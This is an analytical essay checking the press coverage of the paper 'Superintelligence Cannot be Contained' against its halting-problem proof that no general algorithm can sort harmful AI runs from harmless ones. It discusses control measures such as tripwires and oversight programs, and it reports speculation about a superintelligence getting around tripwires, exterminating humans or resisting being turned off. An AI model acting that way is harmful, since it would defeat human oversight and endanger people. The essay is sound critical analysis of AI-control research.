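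The added sentence is probably the clearest explanation of undecidability in either version, but it weakens the case for the title, because any machine that people actually build has a fixed size. The authors still kept their conclusion that checking a superintelligence for harm is harder "from a computability point of view" than spotting a busy beaver, partly because AI programs are so much larger. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, since a very long program can be easy to check. If "harm" means reaching an explicit harmful instruction, as it does in the proof, then at least in that case the two problems are equally hard in the technical sense, because a perfect halting tester would solve both and a solution to either would provide a perfect halting tester.

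The 2021 version also keeps the example of about 40 unsolved five-state machines, which were still unsolved when it appeared. They came from Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, whose 2003 program left 43 machines unresolved. Blanchard and colleagues report that a contributor known as mxdys released a complete computer-checked proof in the spring of 2024, building on two years of work by an online collaboration. None of Skelet's machines ever halts, and the 1989 record of 4,098 symbols is the true maximum, a result that the computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 would never be proved.

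Because no universal tester can exist, the collaboration's members wrote many specialized ones, each of which could settle a large family of machines, and then proved the last 13 cases individually. One of those 13 machines enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine one step at a time. People could try to check particular AI systems similarly, using specialized tools for most of the work and individual proofs for the rest. But settling the five-state machines took decades, even though they start on a blank tape and don't interact with anything, so the example also supports the authors' view that such questions are hard in practice.

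For six-state machines, both versions give a 2010 record of more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a machine found in June 2025 runs for more steps than a power tower of tens whose height is itself far too large to write out. At the end of February 2026, 1,214 six-state machines remained undecided, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026).

Antihydra, one of the hard six-state machines, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts only if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Blanchard and colleagues estimate heuristically that the chance of this ever happening is less than one in 10²²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, yet they expect a proof to be extremely hard. People can be very confident about what a program will do without being able to prove it.

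### The first headline

Journalists first covered the result when only the preprint, which lacked these qualifications, was available. In Motherboard's *Containing a Superintelligent AI Is Theoretically Impossible* (8 July 2016), Jordan Pearson wrote that once an AI becomes superintelligent "it will be impossible to contain it", and that the researchers' own word, "incomputable", was perhaps "even more damning".

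Pearson wrongly attributed the paradox in the proof to having to simulate an AI that already simulates everything else. One universal machine can simulate another without any paradox, and the contradiction comes from assuming a perfect checker. Pearson also cautioned that the result was theory, "not a guarantee about the future material state of the world", and suggested that people might make an algorithm behave properly even if no algorithm can predict all the others. CSER made much the same objection in 2021.

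Alfonseca was less hopeful, telling Motherboard by email that he believed nobody could feasibly guarantee that a superintelligent AI, if one were possible, would never harm people. This claim goes well beyond Theorem 1 because it covers every possible superintelligence, including one designed to be easy to verify. Alfonseca did present it as his belief, not as something the paper had proved.

IMDEA Networks reprinted the article in full that August under the same headline. The 2021 headlines therefore had a precedent, although Motherboard's headline included the word "theoretically" and referred to containing an AI rather than controlling it.

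## What the press release and the headlines said, checked against the paper

The 2021 headlines go back to a press release that the Max Planck Institute for Human Development sent out through a German science news service at 10:39 a.m. on 11 January. On the Max Planck Society's site, the headline is *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, with a narrower subheading that algorithms "cannot contain a harmful artificial intelligence". The subheading is fairly close to the theorem, but most news sites followed the headline.

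### The claims in the release

The release's broadest claim is that it would be "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. Alfonseca and colleagues prove this only in their own narrow sense of "control", which is a general procedure that allows a run if and only if it is harmless, and not in the ordinary sense of keeping an AI safe by whatever means work. Their paper lists eight methods of control from Bostrom's book, including running the AI on inferior hardware, making it depend on rewards that people control, and setting tripwires that shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. The theorem rules out none of them. A tripwire, for example, reacts to what the machine is doing, so it doesn't have to predict the whole run. A clever machine might still find a way around it, but the theorem doesn't address that.

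The press office also wrote that the researchers "show" that existing ideas for controlling a superintelligence have their limits. This part of the paper summarizes Bostrom's arguments in the form of scenarios. For instance, a machine that works for rewards might doubt that its operators would deliver them, or that they would notice it had earned them. These are reasonable concerns, but nobody has proved that they would come true.

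The release then describes a containment algorithm that would simulate the AI, halt it if its behavior looked harmful, and so prevent it from hurting people "under any circumstances". It adds that nobody can build such an algorithm "in our current paradigm of computing". Read literally, this is wrong in the paper's idealized setting, where the controller has the whole program and its input, and harm means reaching an explicit harmful instruction. This algorithm fits the description:

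```
Wait(R, D):
    simulate R(D) in isolation
    if the simulation reaches HarmHumans(): disable R(D)
    if the simulation ends without it:      allow R(D)
```

*Wait* never lets a harmful run through. If the simulation goes on forever, the real run never starts. But this means *Wait* doesn't always reach a decision, and it holds back any harmless run that would never end. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can block every harmful run, allow every harmless one, and always reach a decision. The press office left out the requirement to allow harmless runs, but the theorem doesn't hold without it.

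The words "current paradigm" are also unfortunate, because they suggest that better technology might remove the obstacle. According to the paper's abstract, the obstacle comes from "fundamental limits inherent to computing itself". Even a quantum computer would not help, because an ordinary computer can simulate one, though very slowly. The wording is still defensible, since the proof relies on the Church-Turing thesis.

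The release's most accurate claim, in the eighth of its nine paragraphs, is that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world. The corresponding sentence in the paper is about "an arbitrary instance" of the problem. The release omits that phrase, so a reader could easily conclude that no algorithm can determine whether any particular AI is harmful, which the paper does not prove.

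The press office wrote that the researchers "demonstrate" that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. Alfonseca and colleagues argue this but don't prove it, because they rely on too broad a version of Rice's theorem. Even a correct proof would rule out only a test that works on every possible machine. People could still recognize a particular superintelligent machine by its achievements, for example if it kept solving problems that no human expert had managed to solve.

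The release refers to "calculations" four times, counting the subheading, and never mentions Turing or the halting problem. Readers could reasonably think that somebody had modeled a superintelligence and computed what it would do. The paper has only a short logical proof, with no calculations of that kind.

### Rahwan's explanation

Rahwan, who directed the center where Cebrián worked, tried to explain the result plainly in the release. He said that an algorithm commanding an AI not to destroy the world "could inadvertently halt its own operations", and that people would then not know whether the algorithm was still analyzing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. This would make the algorithm "unusable".

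Alfonseca and colleagues instead assume a perfect checker, one that always finishes with the right answer, and derive a contradiction from that assumption. Such a checker would never stop by accident or leave anyone in doubt. The contradiction doesn't show how a real, imperfect checker would go wrong.

A checker has to stop to give its answer, and an engineer can easily make it display that answer. The difficulty arises when a checker keeps running. Rahwan may have had something like *Wait* in mind. If *Wait* has been running for a year, there is no general way to tell whether it will finish tomorrow or never, and this does follow from the halting problem. But its operators could still use it by setting a deadline of a day and refusing any run it hadn't cleared by then. They would lose some harmless runs, but they would always get a decision.

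### What the release left out

The press office did not mention the paper's paragraph on approximate solutions, which at best would have a small error rate. It also left out the closing discussion, in which Alfonseca and colleagues note that people use phone apps safely without proof, and say it is "not obvious" whether the same would be possible with a superintelligence.

In that discussion they recall a 1965 story by Arthur C. Clarke in which the world's computers take command of society as soon as telephone lines connect them all. People connected their computers and phones long ago, and this has not happened. They also mention a proposal for oversight programs that would monitor and audit running AI systems. The theorem does not rule out this practical form of control.

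The authors' doubt about a superintelligence is reasonable, because a good record with phone apps is weak evidence about a machine that can learn and plan better than the people supervising it. Still, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" left open whether people could keep a superintelligence safe in practice, while the press release said they could not.

Alfonseca and colleagues also say that the theory does establish limits on using one AI to "guarantee a null catastrophic risk of another AI", where "null" means zero. An accurate headline based on that sentence might have been "No program can sort all the safe AIs from all the dangerous ones".

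The picture sent out with the release has little to do with the proof. Its caption, "Endowing AI with noble goals may not prevent unintended consequences", comes from a cartoon in the Alfonseca and colleagues preprint that the authors dropped from the journal version. According to the text published with the picture in Innovation Origins' *'Superintelligent machines are uncontrollable'* (2021), it shows a computer working out that the fastest way to "minimise misery" is to make humankind extinct. This illustrates Bostrom's worry about machines that take their goals too literally. That is a problem of choosing the wrong goal, but the theorem would hold even if everybody agreed on a perfect definition of harm.

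### Cebrián's statement

Cebrián's quote in the press release was more careful than its headline. He said that a superintelligent machine that controls the world "sounds like science fiction", but that some machines already perform important tasks "without programmers fully understanding how they learned it". He said this raised the question of whether such machines "could at some point become uncontrollable and dangerous for humanity". He did not say that they would, or that controlling them was impossible. In Innovation Origins' slightly different wording, Cebrián calls this "an important question for us", as if explaining why the team did the research.

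Cebrián's concern is also different from the one in the proof. He was talking about opacity, meaning that people don't fully understand what a machine has learned, but the theorem applies even to programs they understand completely. *HaltHarm* is two lines long and involves no learning, and the checker has its full text. The authors do bring up opacity in the paper's closing discussion, where they write that machine learning makes a superintelligence's behavior even harder to anticipate. In the journal version they support this by citing *Machine behaviour*, a 2019 *Nature* article that Rahwan and Cebrián wrote with many others.

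Opacity seems the more relevant of the two concerns for the AI systems people now use. These systems learn most of their behavior from data, and nobody has written down what they learned in a form that an engineer could check line by line. That would be a serious obstacle to safety even if the halting problem were solvable.

Several news sites reprinted Cebrián's statement, usually near the end of the article. In it, he asked whether such machines might become uncontrollable, but the headlines said they would.

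### News sites that worked from the release

Innovation Origins, a Dutch technology site, published its article at 5:39 that afternoon, seven hours after the release. Its headline was broader than the institute's, replacing the hypothetical "wouldn't" with the claim that the machines "are uncontrollable". The line below the headline was much better, stating that no algorithm can detect whether a superintelligent AI might harm the world. The article also attributed to the researchers the conclusion that people should "never blindly trust machines", which appears in neither the paper nor the English release.

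Some trade sites ran the release with small changes under their own headlines. Technology Decisions published *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021) on 13 January, with the answer "Scientists think not", and ProcessOnline published *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* on 19 January. IMDEA Networks gave its adaptation the mildest headline, about "the challenge" of control, but the text repeated that control would be impossible and added "with the dangers that that would entail".

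The technology site The Next Web relied on the release, but its headline of 12 January 2021, *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn*, was closer to the theorem than the institute's. It refers to algorithms rather than control in general, though it omits the qualification that some algorithms may work on some machines. The article also quotes the sentence about universal Turing machines from the paper's abstract, so readers could see that the argument came from the theory of computing.

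Robitzki wrote in Futurism's *Scientists: It'd Be Impossible to Control Superintelligent AI* that humanity "will never be able to control" such a machine, though the picture caption read only that doing so "might be impossible". Robitzki's two reasons were that containment would take technology far more advanced than anything people can build today, and that the containment algorithm would have to be at least as powerful as the AI. The first reason may be a misreading of the institute's "current paradigm".

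The proof relies on neither reason. A universal Turing machine can simulate any program, however intelligent, and Theorem 1 would apply even if the checker were far more powerful than the AI it was checking. But the authors themselves had encouraged the idea about power in the preprint. In its last cartoon, someone explains that people will have to trust what the fourth AI tells them because nobody can build a stronger one. The journal version doesn't include this cartoon either.

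### What Alfonseca told reporters

A few reporters published quotes from Alfonseca that were not in the press release. The most useful of their articles is *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI? New Study Says 'No'*, which the AI news site Synced published on 14 January. Alfonseca told Synced by email that people could control a superintelligence "in some cases, but not all".

Three days after the institute's headline appeared, the paper's first author contradicted its plain meaning, as well as the "No" in Synced's headline. His summary is much closer to the theorem. "Some cases" could mean some machines or some situations, but the theorem is compatible with both. His summary is also more hopeful than what he told Motherboard in 2016, when he believed that nobody could feasibly make sure a superintelligent AI would never cause harm. The two statements are consistent, because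 controlling a machine in some cases doesn't guarantee that it will never do harm.

Synced was also unusual in telling readers that the paper had been online since 2016. It was less reliable on the paper's subject, which it described as whether an AI in control of every online machine would cure cancer or "scrap humanity". That scenario comes from the press release. Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could tell harmful program runs from harmless ones, and do not predict whether a superintelligence would do harm.

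Alfonseca told Synced that full control would also be impossible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of fields. He argued that such systems would be equivalent to human beings, and asked whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. The comparison makes the result sound less frightening, because laws, locks and supervision work well enough for most purposes even though nobody can control a person completely. They might not work on a machine far more capable than its supervisors, but the reason would be the machine's abilities, not the halting problem.

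He also said that experts estimated AGI might take another century or more, and that people might never reach it, in which case "our theorem will become just a theoretical exercise". He said this in January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, and many experts now expect AGI far sooner. The remark about the theorem is odd, because the theorem covers all programs, including those people run today. Whether anyone needs to worry about it does depend on the arrival of advanced AI.

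Charles Q. Choi's story for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* also quoted Alfonseca, who traced the question of control back to Asimov's First Law of Robotics in the 1940s. The story was out by 21 January, when Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That's the Good News* (2021) reposted its opening under the original headline. With "may be", this headline was more cautious than the institute's. The bad news it implied was apparently the claim about recognizing superintelligence, which the story made stronger. The paper's wording was "we may not even know", but Choi wrote that the research "quashes any hope" of detecting such an AI on the verge of its creation, in the passage that Electronic Specifier's *Good news about superintelligent AI* reproduces.

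In a later Gizmodo Australia feature, Alfonseca speculated that a superintelligence might decide that "the world would be better without human beings and obliterate us". He added that some people explain the apparent absence of extraterrestrial civilizations by supposing that AIs have replaced them all and have no interest in contacting a lower form of life. This is conjecture about what a superintelligence might want, and the paper contains no evidence for or against it.

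### ScienceAlert and the reissues

The story that circulated longest was David Nield's for the science news site ScienceAlert, published in January 2021 under the headline "Calculations Show It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI". Mind Matters, a website on natural and artificial intelligence, reprinted the opening in *Researchers: It Would Be Impossible To Control Super AI* (2021) and mistook it for the official media release. Mind Matters was skeptical that superintelligence was possible, but did not question whether the headline matched the proof.

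In ScienceAlert, Nield explained the halting problem, which the institute had not mentioned. Nield wrote that people can know whether some specific programs will halt, but that no method works for every possible program. The rest of the explanation is less accurate. Nield wrote that controlling a superintelligence would require simulating it, and that people can't simulate what they can't comprehend. But a computer can run or simulate a program that nobody understands. Nield also attributed to Alfonseca and colleagues the view that people can't set rules such as "cause no harm to humans" without understanding what scenarios an AI might come up with. But in their proof, they assume that somebody has already written perfect rules.

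ScienceAlert reissued the story at least twice. One version, apparently from later in 2021, quotes Rahwan as having spoken "back in January". Another appeared on 18 September 2022 under the headline "Researchers Say It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI", according to Mind Matters' *Two Computer Doomsday Scenarios*. The new headline was better because it no longer claimed that calculations had shown anything, but the text was nearly the same. An undated ScienceAlert page with matching wording says scientists delivered their verdict "in 2021" and, two paragraphs later, still refers to "the new paper". Neither reissue mentions CSER's February 2021 reply, which objected to popular summaries that made the paper sound like a refutation of safe AI design.

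In late 2022 Mind Matters summarized the paper as concluding that a superintelligence would be a HAL 9000 "that couldn't just be turned off", a reference to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The paper contains no argument about off switches, and its *Control* function assumes that people can disable the machine whenever they choose.

The story also appears in a database of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry, *Scientists Warn of Uncontrollable Superintelligent AI Risk* (2021), is dated 11 January. The summary, written by an AI system, cites "multiple studies by international researchers" and classifies the warning as a "credible future hazard". The entry lists physical death under "harm types".
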